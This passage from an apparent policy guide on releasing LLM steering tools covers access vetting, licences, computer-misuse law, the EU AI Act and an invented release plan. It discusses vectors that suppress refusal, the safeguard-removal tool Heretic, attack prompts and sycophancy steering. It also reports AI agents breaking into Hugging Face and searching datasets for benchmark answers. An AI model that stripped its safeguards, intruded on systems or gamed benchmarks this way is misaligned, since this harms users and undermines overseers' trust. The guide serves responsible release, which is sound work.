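A third reply is to take the decision away from the publisher. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends an independently mediated programme for researchers. A mediator could apply the same criteria to many projects and would have less reason than the publisher to turn away critics. Bucknall and Trager also consider a third-party organisation, but warn that it could make AI research harder to enter or give leading companies more power. Most steering projects could not afford to fund such an organisation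 alone.

Favouring famous institutions doesn't reliably prevent leaks. The LLaMA and UK Biobank leaks both began with approved access. These cases are a reason to give more weight to how applicants will store a file than to where they work, though they don't show that unknown applicants are safer, because they include no comparison. Excluding whole countries because the sale listings involved Chinese hospitals would shut out many honest applicants and do nothing about shared passwords elsewhere.

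One reviewer can read the planned experiment and storage arrangements without seeing the applicant's name, country or institution, while another verifies the applicant's identity. The publisher can then check its decisions for bias by comparing approval rates between groups. With only 20 requests in each group, a gap between 90% and 75% is only three approvals and could easily be chance, so it makes sense to reread the rejected applications before changing the rules.

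## Limiting use to models the user controls

Besides vetting who gets a file, publishers can limit which models people use it on, most often by asking them to work only on models they control. "Control" can mean holding the weights, having the operator's permission, or being responsible for a system that other people use.

### What "control" can mean

| Meaning | Example | What it permits | What it does not permit |
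|---|---|---|---|
| Possession: holding the weights and running them | A student runs a downloaded Llama model on a university computer | In practice, any change to that copy | Uses that the model's licence or the computer's owner forbids |
| Permission: the operator has agreed | A bank hires a tester to attack its chatbot | The agreed tests on that chatbot | Tests on other systems, or after the agreement ends |
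| Responsibility: answering for a system that others use | A shop runs a steered chatbot for its customers | Choosing how the chatbot behaves | Leaving customers unaware of known dangers |

People often have one kind of control without the others. An administrator at a hosting company may be able to alter a customer's model without permission. A shop that builds its chatbot on a closed model is responsible for the chatbot but cannot steer the model. Someone who lives in Paris can have a copy of a Llama 4 model's weights but no right to use them, because Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* does not license its multimodal models (those that also handle images) to individuals or companies based in the European Union.

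Responsibility is the least settled of these in law. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a nonprofit sued OpenAI in a California court in September 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the claim that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI says the suit has no merit. If the court accepts the claim, people who steer an agent and let it act on other computers could face similar suits.

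### How far the limit enforces itself

Licence conditions depend on people obeying them, but steering also has a technical limit. Dang and Ngo (2026), who released their code openly, argue in *Selective Steering* that steering requires direct access to a model's internals, so it "cannot be applied to API-only deployments". An ordinary API, the interface through which programs send requests to a service, exchanges only text, so users have no way to add a steering vector.

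Limiting use to models the user controls works even when users are dishonest. But the limit depends on access rather than permission, so it would not stop an administrator at a hosting company from using the tools on the models hosted there. It also doesn't apply to services such as NDIF that accept interventions, where the host has to decide which ones to allow.

Prompts, unlike steering, can be used on models the user doesn't control. Someone can use a steered model at home to write attack prompts and then send them to any chatbot. Many will fail, since only 7% of the attacks that Bayoumi and colleagues transferred from one defended model to another succeeded, but failed attempts take little effort. A project that releases both a steering library and a set of attack prompts can therefore rely on Dang and Ngo's argument only for the library.

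Limiting use to models the user controls is also a weaker argument for release than it looks, because the limit mainly protects the operators of closed models. It does not protect the victims of a fraudster who steers a downloaded copy.

Steered models can also harm people who use them without knowing they are steered. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026) published vectors that push four open-weight models towards sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. They computed each vector from 100 pairs of answers, each with one answer endorsing a user's false belief and one correcting it. They wanted to test whether defences for chatbots that remember earlier conversations still work when the model itself is biased.

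Three language models judged the results. On questions of fact, steering significantly increased sycophancy according to all three judges for Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5 Mini, two for Qwen 2.5 7B, and none for Llama 3.1 8B. Mistral became more sycophantic at a steering strength of 2.5, well below the strength of 6 at which its answers broke down. A company could therefore make a financial adviser chatbot more agreeable while its text still looked normal. Steering in the opposite direction did not significantly reduce sycophancy in any of the team's tests.

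### What the licences forbid

The licences that steering projects are most likely to encounter don't use control as their test.

| Terms | Main limits on use | Is it enough to run your own copy of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Caution on Qwen-Scope's model cards | No interference with a model's capabilities except for scientific research; no harmful content | No |
| Llama 4's acceptable-use policy | A long list that includes fraud, malicious code and removing safety measures | No |
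| MIT and Apache 2.0 | None | The question does not arise |

The caution for *Qwen-Scope* prohibits using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities". Read literally, this means a company can't use a dictionary to stop its chatbot from slipping into Chinese, because steering interferes with the model and the purpose is commercial. Yet the same card advertises the dictionaries for steering and improving models. A scientist who suppresses refusal in an experiment seems to meet the research condition, but may break the separate ban on generating violent or discriminatory content when the model answers.

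Users can't settle such questions themselves, because the caution gives the project owner the right of final interpretation. It also says violators lose their authorisation automatically, but it is uncertain how binding the text is. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that model cards list uses outside a model's intended scope but are not legally binding. Qwen's card has a separate licence file, and a publisher who wants a condition to be binding should put it in the licence.

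Llama's restrictions are more clearly part of a contract, since Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* and *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* both incorporate the acceptable-use policy. The Llama 4 policy forbids taking or facilitating any action "to intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". Suppressing refusal on one's own computer appears to break this rule, whatever the purpose. Publishing a vector for doing so may also break it, because it helps others suppress refusal.

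Researchers and academic institutions can ask Meta for an exception to its prohibited uses, and the company promises in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* to consider requests case by case. Researchers who need to weaken Llama's refusals should ask before publication and keep the answer. They should also save a copy of the policy for the version of Llama they used, because each licence links to a web page that Meta can edit. According to ConductAtlas, Meta changed only the web addresses when it edited the Llama 3 licence in August 2026, but a later edit could change the rules.

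The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences let people use, change and redistribute software for any purpose if they keep the required notices. A publisher can release its own steering code under either licence, but Meta's conditions still apply to an altered Llama checkpoint in the same repository. Anyone who distributes such a checkpoint must include the Llama licence and a notice, and anything built on it must prominently display "Built with Llama".

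The licence terms are less clear for feature dictionaries. If someone uses Llama 3.1 or later to create or train another AI model, Meta requires that model's name to start with "Llama". A sparse autoencoder trained on Llama's activations may count as another AI model, but a name such as Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* meets the requirement either way. The licences for Llama 2 and the original Llama 3 restrict using any part of the model to train another one, so a publisher of dictionaries for those versions should ask Meta first.

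A project can avoid most of these problems by choosing a different model. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found that 12.1% of models had licences with behavioural restrictions and 61.5% had open-source licences. It lists Llama and Google's Gemma as models with such restrictions, and the Qwen, Mistral, Granite and Phi families as models without them. The caution on Qwen-Scope is therefore stricter than the licences of many of the models Qwen-Scope was made for.

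Restrictions on a tool also matter only to people who need that particular tool. The startup Kroonen AI trained its *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026) in about four hours on one consumer graphics card and released it under the Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone who objects to Qwen's caution can use it instead or train their own. One small autoencoder can't replace Qwen-Scope, which covers every layer, but it may be enough for someone who only wants to find a single feature.

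### Why use restrictions conflict with open source

The Open Source Definition is a list of ten criteria maintained by the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit. The sixth prohibits licences from restricting anyone's use of the program in a specific field of endeavour, such as business or genetic research, so that users do not have to ask whether the author approves of their work. A licence that bans non-scientific use does not meet this criterion.

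A condition that limits users to steering models they control doesn't single out a profession or industry, so its supporters could argue that it meets the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. But it restricts what users may do with a program they already have, and the Initiative would be unlikely to approve it. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Initiative rejects Llama's licence and accuses Meta of "open washing". The Free Software Foundation reached a similar verdict on Llama 3.1 in January 2025. According to Slashdot's *FSF*, it objected that the licence gives Meta powers that only elected governments should exercise, through legislation.

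The condition also has practical drawbacks. A publisher that adds it should call its code "source-available" instead of open source, and some companies and software collections will not accept the code. If the tool includes someone else's code under the GPL, a common licence that gives every later user the same freedoms, the publisher is not allowed to add the condition.

### Who can enforce the terms, and whether anyone has

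Normally only the licensor can enforce a licence, not someone harmed by a steered model. The licensor first has to discover the violation. Meta acknowledges that it cannot see what people type into a downloaded model or what the model answers, unless they publish it or send it to Meta. A small research team would know even less and could rarely afford a lawsuit.

The legal basis for such restrictions is also uncertain. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Henderson and Lemley observed that no model creator had tried to enforce its terms of use through damages or a court order, though some accounts had been suspended. They doubt that copyright covers model weights. Without copyright, a licensor has to rely on contract law, which mainly binds people who accepted the terms, and someone who gets the file from a friend may never have accepted them.

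Some licences, including the 2024 licence for Qwen2.5-72B, try to solve this by treating use as acceptance (ScanCode LicenseDB, *Qwen License Agreement 2024*). That works poorly for the many users who never see the text. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* describes a February 2026 audit in which 95.8% of the models labelled "permissive" on Hugging Face lacked the licence text that their own licences require. Notices about the model reached the finished application in only 5.75% of cases. If so many publishers omit a short standard licence, a special condition about control is unlikely to reach more users.

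Meta has since gone beyond suspending accounts. In May 2026 a company acting for it sent a legal notice to the project behind Heretic, the tool for removing safeguards. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* reports that the project removed every version of Llama from the repositories it controlled. It also set up a copy of its code in Germany and announced more copies elsewhere. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* likewise describes a demand covering versions of Llama, not the program that made them.

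The episode shows that a licence can have some effect without a court ruling, at least when the licensor is a large company and the recipient publishes under a known name. It also shows how limited that effect is, since the notice did not affect the tool or anyone who runs it on Llama in private.

Henderson and Lemley would leave most of these limits to legislation. They argue that private terms discourage good-faith research and restrict competition, though they acknowledge that weak terms leave developers with fewer ways to prevent misuse. Leaving most limits to legislation is also better for steering tools. Fraud is illegal whatever the software's licence, and the prospect of breaching a contract is unlikely to deter a fraudster. Researchers with reputations to protect and companies with lawyers are the most likely to obey a restriction, so a badly worded one mostly stops legitimate work.

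### Testing other people's systems

Laws against computer misuse are based on permission. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access one has. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to knowingly access a program or data without authorisation. Both laws would prohibit breaking into a company's server to steer its model, but neither prohibits steering a downloaded model on one's own computer, because that involves nobody else's system.

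Sending attack prompts to a public chatbot is harder to classify. The tester has an account and uses the service in the normal way, but its terms may forbid the test. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to obtain information do not exceed their authorised access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. The Court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits. A tester who has only broken the terms therefore has a reasonable but uncertain defence in the United States.

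In Britain, the publisher may also be liable under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, which makes it an offence to supply a program or data while believing that somebody is likely to use it to commit one of the Act's main offences. A general steering library carries little legal risk because it cannot reach other people's systems. A program that automatically attacks a named company's chatbot carries more risk. Written terms that limit use to authorised targets may help show what the publisher intended, but they would not help a publisher who knew that most users ignored them.

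Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. This is a policy rather than a law, and it does not stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. It covers research into security flaws, which may not include testing whether a chatbot gives biased or dangerous advice.

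Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a broader safe harbour in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). AI companies would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. The companies would also protect these researchers from losing their accounts, for example by letting independent reviewers decide who qualifies.

Both promises suit research on hosted models. Someone who steers a downloaded Llama doesn't need an account or break into any system, but may still violate the ban on removing safety measures. A useful safe harbour for open-weight models would therefore be a licence exception for good-faith research. Meta's offer to consider individual requests is weaker because researchers have to reveal their plans and wait for approval from a company that their results may embarrass.

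### Tools and modified models under the EU AI Act

Under Article 25 of the European Union's AI Act, companies that supply components for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information it needs. The article exempts people who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is itself a general-purpose AI model. A public steering library would normally be exempt.

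A restrictive licence could disqualify a tool from the open-source exemption. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a model limited to research or non-commercial use does not count as free and open source. The guidelines do not cover tools, but a regulator could easily apply the same reasoning to a steering library with a research-only clause. The publisher might then take on duties that it would have avoided with an MIT licence.

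The Act also places duties on whoever provides a general-purpose model, and someone who modifies a model can become a provider. The Commission's guidelines set an indicative threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original. A common estimate of training compute is:

**operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Meta trained Llama 3.3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. That took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. Retraining the model on 4,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of the threshold. Adding a steering vector involves no training.

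The threshold measures the work that went into a modification, not its effect. Someone who removes a model's refusals will therefore almost never become its provider under this test, even though the change makes the model much more dangerous than a large amount of harmless extra training would. Being below the threshold is not evidence that an altered checkpoint is safe to publish.

Running a steered model for other people brings different duties. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but does not require telling them that it has been steered. Article 5 bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. This ban might cover a chatbot steered to talk people into ruinous loans, but probably not one steered to be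 slightly too agreeable, so the publisher's own terms would have to cover the latter.

### A model clause and two hard cases

A short clause can address all three meanings of control:

> You may use this tool to read or change a model only if you run the model yourself, on equipment you are entitled to use, or have its operator's written permission. If other people use the changed model, you must disclose to them, where they use it, any change that could affect their safety or decisions. You may not use prompts made with this tool on anyone else's system without the operator's permission.

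The wording about equipment covers a rented server, which the user controls but does not own. The clause does not limit use to research, so a company may use the tool to fix a product.

A company might download Mistral 7B, steer it with a sycophancy vector because customers rate agreeable answers more highly, and offer it as a budgeting assistant. It would meet the first condition because it runs the model itself. The second condition would require it to tell customers about the steering, because an assistant that endorses a bad plan can affect their decisions. A notice such as "This assistant tends to agree with you, even when you may be wrong" would be enough, though few companies would want to display it. "We have customised this assistant" would be too vague. A company that steers its chatbot to answer in Spanish would not need a notice.

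The clause leads to the right answer here, but the publisher would probably never learn of a violation. Meta has the same difficulty with a similar rule for Llama 4, which requires users to disclose known dangers to the people who use their systems. An employee or an outside tester would have to notice the change and report it, so the publisher should at least provide an address for reports.

Suppose an independent researcher uses the tool on a copy of Llama to develop prompts that weaken refusal. Before warning the provider of a hosted model, the researcher wants to check whether the prompts also work on that model. The clause forbids this test without the provider's permission. If the provider doesn't answer emails, a strict reading of the clause protects it from embarrassment but leaves its users exposed to the flaw.

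The publisher can partly fix this by stating that a provider's public programme for testing or reporting flaws counts as permission for any test within its rules. Where no such programme exists, the researcher can send the prompts to the provider without trying them. The clause still does not bind a stranger who finds the prompts in the researcher's paper, because that person never used the tool or accepted its terms. To prevent such use, the publisher has to restrict the prompts themselves.

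The clause is most useful where the publisher can withdraw access. The publisher of a hosted demo can close the account of someone who breaks the terms, and the publisher of a gated file can refuse them later versions. For public code, an open-source licence will usually work better, with the same text included in the README as a request. Careful users will follow the request, the code remains open source, and the publisher avoids implying that it can monitor everyone else.

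## A release plan worked through from inventory to withdrawal

The Tiller project is invented, including all its figures and events. Three researchers at a small laboratory have built a steering library for an open-weight chat model with 30 billion parameters. They also have 40 steering vectors, one feature dictionary, one altered checkpoint and 2,500 attack prompts with the model's outputs, and they plan a web demo.

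The model came out two months ago and is about as capable as others of its size. The team searched Hugging Face, GitHub and Ollama, a registry of models that people run on their own computers, and found no copy with the safeguards removed. The team also tried the attack prompts on the three commercial chatbots whose terms allowed it, and none worked.

### Deciding item by item

The team tested all 40 vectors on harmful requests, adding and subtracting each one. Two vectors reduce refusal when added. A third, which the team built to make the model more cautious, reduces it when subtracted. The team removed the component along the refusal direction from the other 37, using the cleaning step that Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested. This also helps with combinations, because if no vector at a layer has a component along that direction, no sum of them does either. Cleaned vectors could still affect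 refusal in later layers, so the team tested them again, alone and in random combinations.

The altered checkpoint has one of the refusal-reducing vectors built into its weights. The team randomly split the attack prompts into 2,000 to share and 500 to keep as a private test.

| Item | Choice | Reason | Strongest reason against | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering library | Public, with a harmless example | It works on many models, and similar tools are public | With suitable prompts it can compute a vector against refusal | Nothing likely; the team would remove any preset that suppresses refusal |
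| 37 cleaned vectors | Public, with test results | Others can check and reuse them | The tests may have missed a side effect | A report that one weakens refusal |
| 3 vectors that reduce refusal | Approved people only | They work at once, and this model has no public equivalent | Free tools can strip the model in minutes | An easily found stripped copy |
| Feature dictionary | Public, without labels for refusal features | It is costly to train, and misusers have cheaper methods | Users can find those features themselves | Evidence that it makes misuse easier than computing a vector does |
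| Altered checkpoint | Withheld, with measurements published | Anyone could run it, and approved researchers can rebuild it | Nobody can check the exact file | A finding that others cannot reproduce from the vectors |
| Plain requests and success labels | Public | Similar requests are public, and the labels let others recalculate results | The requests can help compute a vector against refusal | A request that itself teaches something dangerous |
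| 2,000 attack prompts | Approved people only | They may work on chatbots that the team has not tested | Vetting slows honest researchers | Success on commercial systems, or a public copy |
| 500 attack prompts | Withheld | Publication would spoil the private test | Outsiders have to trust the team's scores | A leak |
| Harmful outputs | Withheld, with a second judge's scores published | Some are usable without any model | Readers cannot correct wrong labels | A reviewer who needs to rescore them under supervision |
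| Web demo | Live for a year, with ten cleaned vectors at fixed strengths | People without the hardware can try it, and the team can close it | Recorded answers would show almost the same | Little use, or more flags than the team can review |

The hardest choice is whether to release the three vectors, because withholding them would probably help for only a few months. Somebody will probably strip Tiller's model soon anyway. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports that people published about 89 newly stripped models a month on Hugging Face before the removal tool Heretic appeared, and about 338 a month afterwards.

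A short delay may still be worthwhile if it has few drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and a ready-made vector would spare them most of the effort. 10a Labs found that new GitHub applications built on models with their safeguards removed began to increase in mid-2025, months before Heretic but at about the time when Ollama made such models easy to install. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that convenience drives use more than supply does. A language model also sorted the data without human checks.

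The hours below are estimates based on a minute to read each attack record, 30 access requests a year at an hour and a half each, and three hours a week for the demo.

| Work | Hours before release | Hours in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Library: divide the repository and search it for leftovers | 30 | 10 |
| Vectors: test, clean and document | 25 | 5 |
| Dictionary and checkpoint: measure and document | 15 | 5 |
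| Attack corpus: read, split and mark copies | 60 | 5 |
| Access requests | 10 | 45 |
| Web demo | 40 | 156 |
| Reports, monitoring and quarterly reviews | 5 | 48 |
| **Total** | **185** | **274** |

The 459 hours are almost three months of one person's work, and the demo takes 196 of them. Reading 1,000 recorded answers instead, at 30 seconds each, would take about eight hours. The team still chooses the live demo because it wants to see what visitors try, but it sets a closing date in advance. A team that could not spare the hours should drop the demo before cutting the reviews.

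### Reports and copies

Two members of the team check the inbox for reports, so that someone still reads them when one is on holiday. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and found that many researchers did not know which systems existed. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Most forms had a field for the model's name but not for details that developers need to fix a flaw, such as the model's version and how the person reporting had accessed it.

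Tiller's form therefore has fields for the file and version, the layer and strength, what happened, and whether the team may pass the report on. Reporters don't have to give a name. If the fault lies in the base model, its developer needs the report too. Longpre and colleagues built an open-source system that can send one report to several organisations, so the reporter would only have to fill in one form.

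Once a month, someone spends two hours looking for copies. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original stripped models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 per original. Three accounts had made 52% of the copies, so the team can check the busiest accounts first. Copiers usually convert files to another format, so the checksum no longer matches. For a vector, the team can read the numbers from the converted file and compute their cosine similarity to the original vector. Changing the format or scale does not affect this measure.

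Published checksums still help people detect a substituted file when they download Tiller. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five that hid a Windows trojan. People had downloaded them 2,428 times, and one copy was still on Ollama.

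None of this shows what people do with the files in private. Tse and colleagues suggest using indirect signals, such as patterns of abuse on comparable hosted systems. Tiller's closest equivalent is the demo's log, since visitors who try to misuse the demo may resemble people who misuse the files at home.

### Tracing where a model came from

In the second month, a stranger uploads a version of the 30-billion-parameter model that no longer refuses requests. The team wants to know whether somebody has leaked its withheld checkpoint.

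Model provenance methods try to establish which model another one descends from. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes watermarks, which a developer builds into a model, from heritage inference, which looks for inherited traces. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes a heritage inference score, computed from weights alone, that separated fine-tuned, merged, pruned and compressed descendants from independently trained models. It also warns that a score does not prove origin without release records and human review.

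This test can't answer Tiller's question. The stranger's model and the team's checkpoint both descend from the same base model, so they would appear related even if the stranger had never seen Tiller's files. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) offers a test of which of two related checkpoints came first, but it doesn't apply when neither checkpoint was derived from the other.

The team could instead subtract the base model's weights from both versions and compare the changes. If the changes differ greatly, the stranger probably made the model independently. Similar changes are harder to interpret, because two people who remove refusal from the same model may find nearly the same direction. A small random pattern added to the weights when the team made the checkpoint would be better evidence of copying, because an independent version would not contain it. Casper and colleagues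 caution that even robust watermarks may not survive several kinds of modification combined.

Other methods work when the suspect model is available only as a chatbot.

- *Stemma* (2026) compares a source model with a suspect that returns only text. It assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect to evade the test.
- *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on the fact that models remember recent training examples better than earlier ones. A descendant's behaviour should therefore correlate with the order of the original's training data. Tiller's team doesn't know that order for the base model and did no training of its own.
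- *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) returns a set of likely relatives at a chosen level of confidence, which suits a case with many candidates.

All these methods are more useful to the developer of a base model than to the publisher of a steering tool. Steering with a Tiller vector does not change the weights, so testing the weights would identify only the base model. Testing every public model would also produce too many false alarms. Even at a hypothetical false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a test of 3.27 million repositories would flag about 3,270 unrelated ones. The team should test only models it already has reason to suspect.

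### Version notes and scheduled reviews

In the fourth month, a user reports that a vector for brief answers weakens refusal at high strength. The team confirms this, withdraws the vector and publishes a corrected one. The version note gives the date, the new checksum, the refusal rates before and after the correction, and the strengths at which the old file is unsafe. People who don't read the note will keep using the old vector.

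The team leaves the old page up with a warning instead of deleting it. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that after a Hugging Face model's owner deletes or transfers it, an attacker who takes over the name can supply a malicious file to software that fetches the model by name.

Some changes call for new tests even if nobody reports a problem. Tse and colleagues list new training data, new post-training methods, architecture changes, added tools and a different mode of release. For Tiller, the equivalents are new examples used to make a vector, an updated base model, an agent that uses the steered model, and a move from restricted to public files.

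Every three months the team also reviews the files it has withheld. For each file, it asks whether an equivalent is now public, whether anyone has needed the file, and whether recent events have made it more dangerous. It writes down the answers even when nothing changes.

At the first review, the stranger's stripped model is easy to find and works well, so the team makes the three vectors public. The team still withholds the checkpoint because anyone can now rebuild it, and another ready-to-run copy would have no scientific value. It also keeps the attack prompts restricted because a stripped copy of this model doesn't make it easier to attack other people's chatbots.

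### When restricted prompts leak

In the seventh month, the monthly search finds a canary string in a public GitHub repository. An approved researcher used a command that uploaded every file in a folder, including the 2,000 prompts. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* advises against such catch-all commands for this reason.

| When | What the team does |
|---|---|
| First hour | Identifies the copy from its string, suspends the researcher's access, and replaces any passwords or keys that leaked with it |
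| First day | Has the researcher take the repository offline, and sends the exact addresses of other copies to the sites that host them |
| First week | Tells other approved users, and tests the prompts again on commercial chatbots in case their providers need a warning |
| First month | Publishes what leaked, how it happened and what has changed |

GitHub explains that data can survive in other people's copies, cached pages and proposed changes that refer to it, even after the owner removes it from the version history. A colleague with an old copy can put the data back by accident. Anyone with an old copy can also compare it with the rewritten history and find exactly what the owner wanted to hide. The team therefore asks for removal quietly and publishes its account afterwards.

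Takedown requests need exact addresses because a broad request can affect legitimate projects. After Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its program Claude Code in March 2026, its copyright notice covered about 8,100 GitHub repositories. Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Counters Massive Code Leak With 8,000 Copyright Takedowns* (2026) reports that these included legitimate copies of code the company had published itself, and that Anthropic retracted most of the notice. Exact addresses don't guarantee removal, however. When reporters sent Hugging Face the addresses of models for making sexual deepfakes, it removed only some of the models, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

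The team can model its public statement on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) about the July break-in. The disclosure describes what the intruder had reached, what the company had fixed and what it was still checking, and gives a contact address. Hugging Face published it before knowing whose system was responsible, and three days after the attack ended, going by the dates in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). A small team can also warn people before it has a complete explanation.

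The break-in also affects where to keep a private test. Forlini reports that OpenAI's agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to help them pass a benchmark. Gated access on a hosting site does little against an intruder who bypasses it, so Tiller keeps its 500 private prompts encrypted on a machine with no internet connection. The test is still usable after the leak because no approved user received those prompts.

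### What the team can still withdraw

The demo closes as planned at the end of the year. People can then no longer use Tiller's computers, but they can still use the public vectors, just as Goodfire's features remained available after Ember closed. The team can also end an approval and stop answering questions about an old version, but it can't recall files that people have already downloaded.

Casper and colleagues recount that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o and restored an earlier version, after outsiders found the update too eager to agree and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

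Even a fast withdrawal may come too late. Microsoft removed its WizardLM 2 model within hours because the company had skipped a required safety test, but several people had downloaded it and uploaded copies elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* argues that stopping downloads can still slow the spread, and that a safer replacement can make the old version obsolete sooner. A replacement works for Tiller's faulty vector, but not for a leaked vector that suppresses refusals, because its users want the harmful effect.

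### Changing one fact at a time

Each row returns to the original plan, before any of the year's events, and changes a single fact.

| Changed fact | What moves | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| The base model is much more capable, for example at exploiting software flaws | The three vectors and the 2,000 prompts move to supervised use, and the demo becomes a page of recorded answers | The library, cleaned vectors, dictionary, plain requests and labels stay public; the rest stays withheld |
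| The prompts work on commercial systems | The 2,000 prompts go only to the affected providers until they have a fix | Everything else |
| A full copy of the withheld prompts is already online and easy to find | All 2,500 prompts become public | Everything else, including the outputs if the copy does not contain them |

With a more capable model, one leaked vector could cause serious harm, so approving people one by one no longer offers enough protection. The decision about the dictionary is less clear-cut, but it stays public because computing a vector that suppresses refusal would still take a misuser less effort without it than with it. If someone had already published a copy of the capable model with refusal removed, the vectors would add little and could be public too.

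If the prompts work on commercial systems, the vectors stay in their current tier, since nobody can use them through an ordinary chatbot. The prompts return to the approved tier once the embargo has ended and reworded versions fail on the updated systems.

When the prompts are already online, vetting requests for them burdens only honest researchers. If 20 of the 30 yearly requests were for prompts, releasing them publicly would save the team 30 hours a year. The team would spend some of that time writing 500 new prompts, because the old private test is no longer reliable. A partial copy in an obscure folder would not justify a public release, since most people who would misuse the prompts would never find it.

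### How a reviewer can tell whether the policy is real

Published documents often give a reviewer little information. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models from 2025. None mentioned staged release or provenance methods for safety, and only the report for OpenAI's gpt-oss described tests of what happens when someone tampers with the model. They point out that a developer may do such work without reporting it, so a reviewer who finds a gap should ask the developer about it before calling a policy empty.

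| What to check | Sign of a considered policy | Sign of a nominal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | A separate choice and reason for each file | One sentence about "responsible release" for the whole project |
| Evidence | Refusal rates with and without each vector, at both signs | A statement that the tool is meant for research |
| Comparison | Named public alternatives, with the date of the search | "Similar tools already exist" |
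| Objections | The best reason against each choice, and what would reverse it | Only reasons that support the choice |
| Access | Numbers of requests, approvals and waiting times | "Available on request", with no record of any request |
| Upkeep | Named people, budgeted hours and a substitute | An address that belonged to a student who has left |
| Reviews | Dated entries, some of which changed a decision | A promise to review "as needed" |

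A team can write most of the middle column without intending to act on it, so the reviewer should also test the policy. The reviewer can send a question to the contact address to see whether anyone answers, and try to rebuild one withheld item from the public files to see whether the restriction is effective. The reviewer can also ask which decision the team found hardest and compare the answer with the written reasons. The amount released doesn't show how carefully the team decided, because its comparisons may support releasing everything, and it could have withheld everything without looking at the files one by one.
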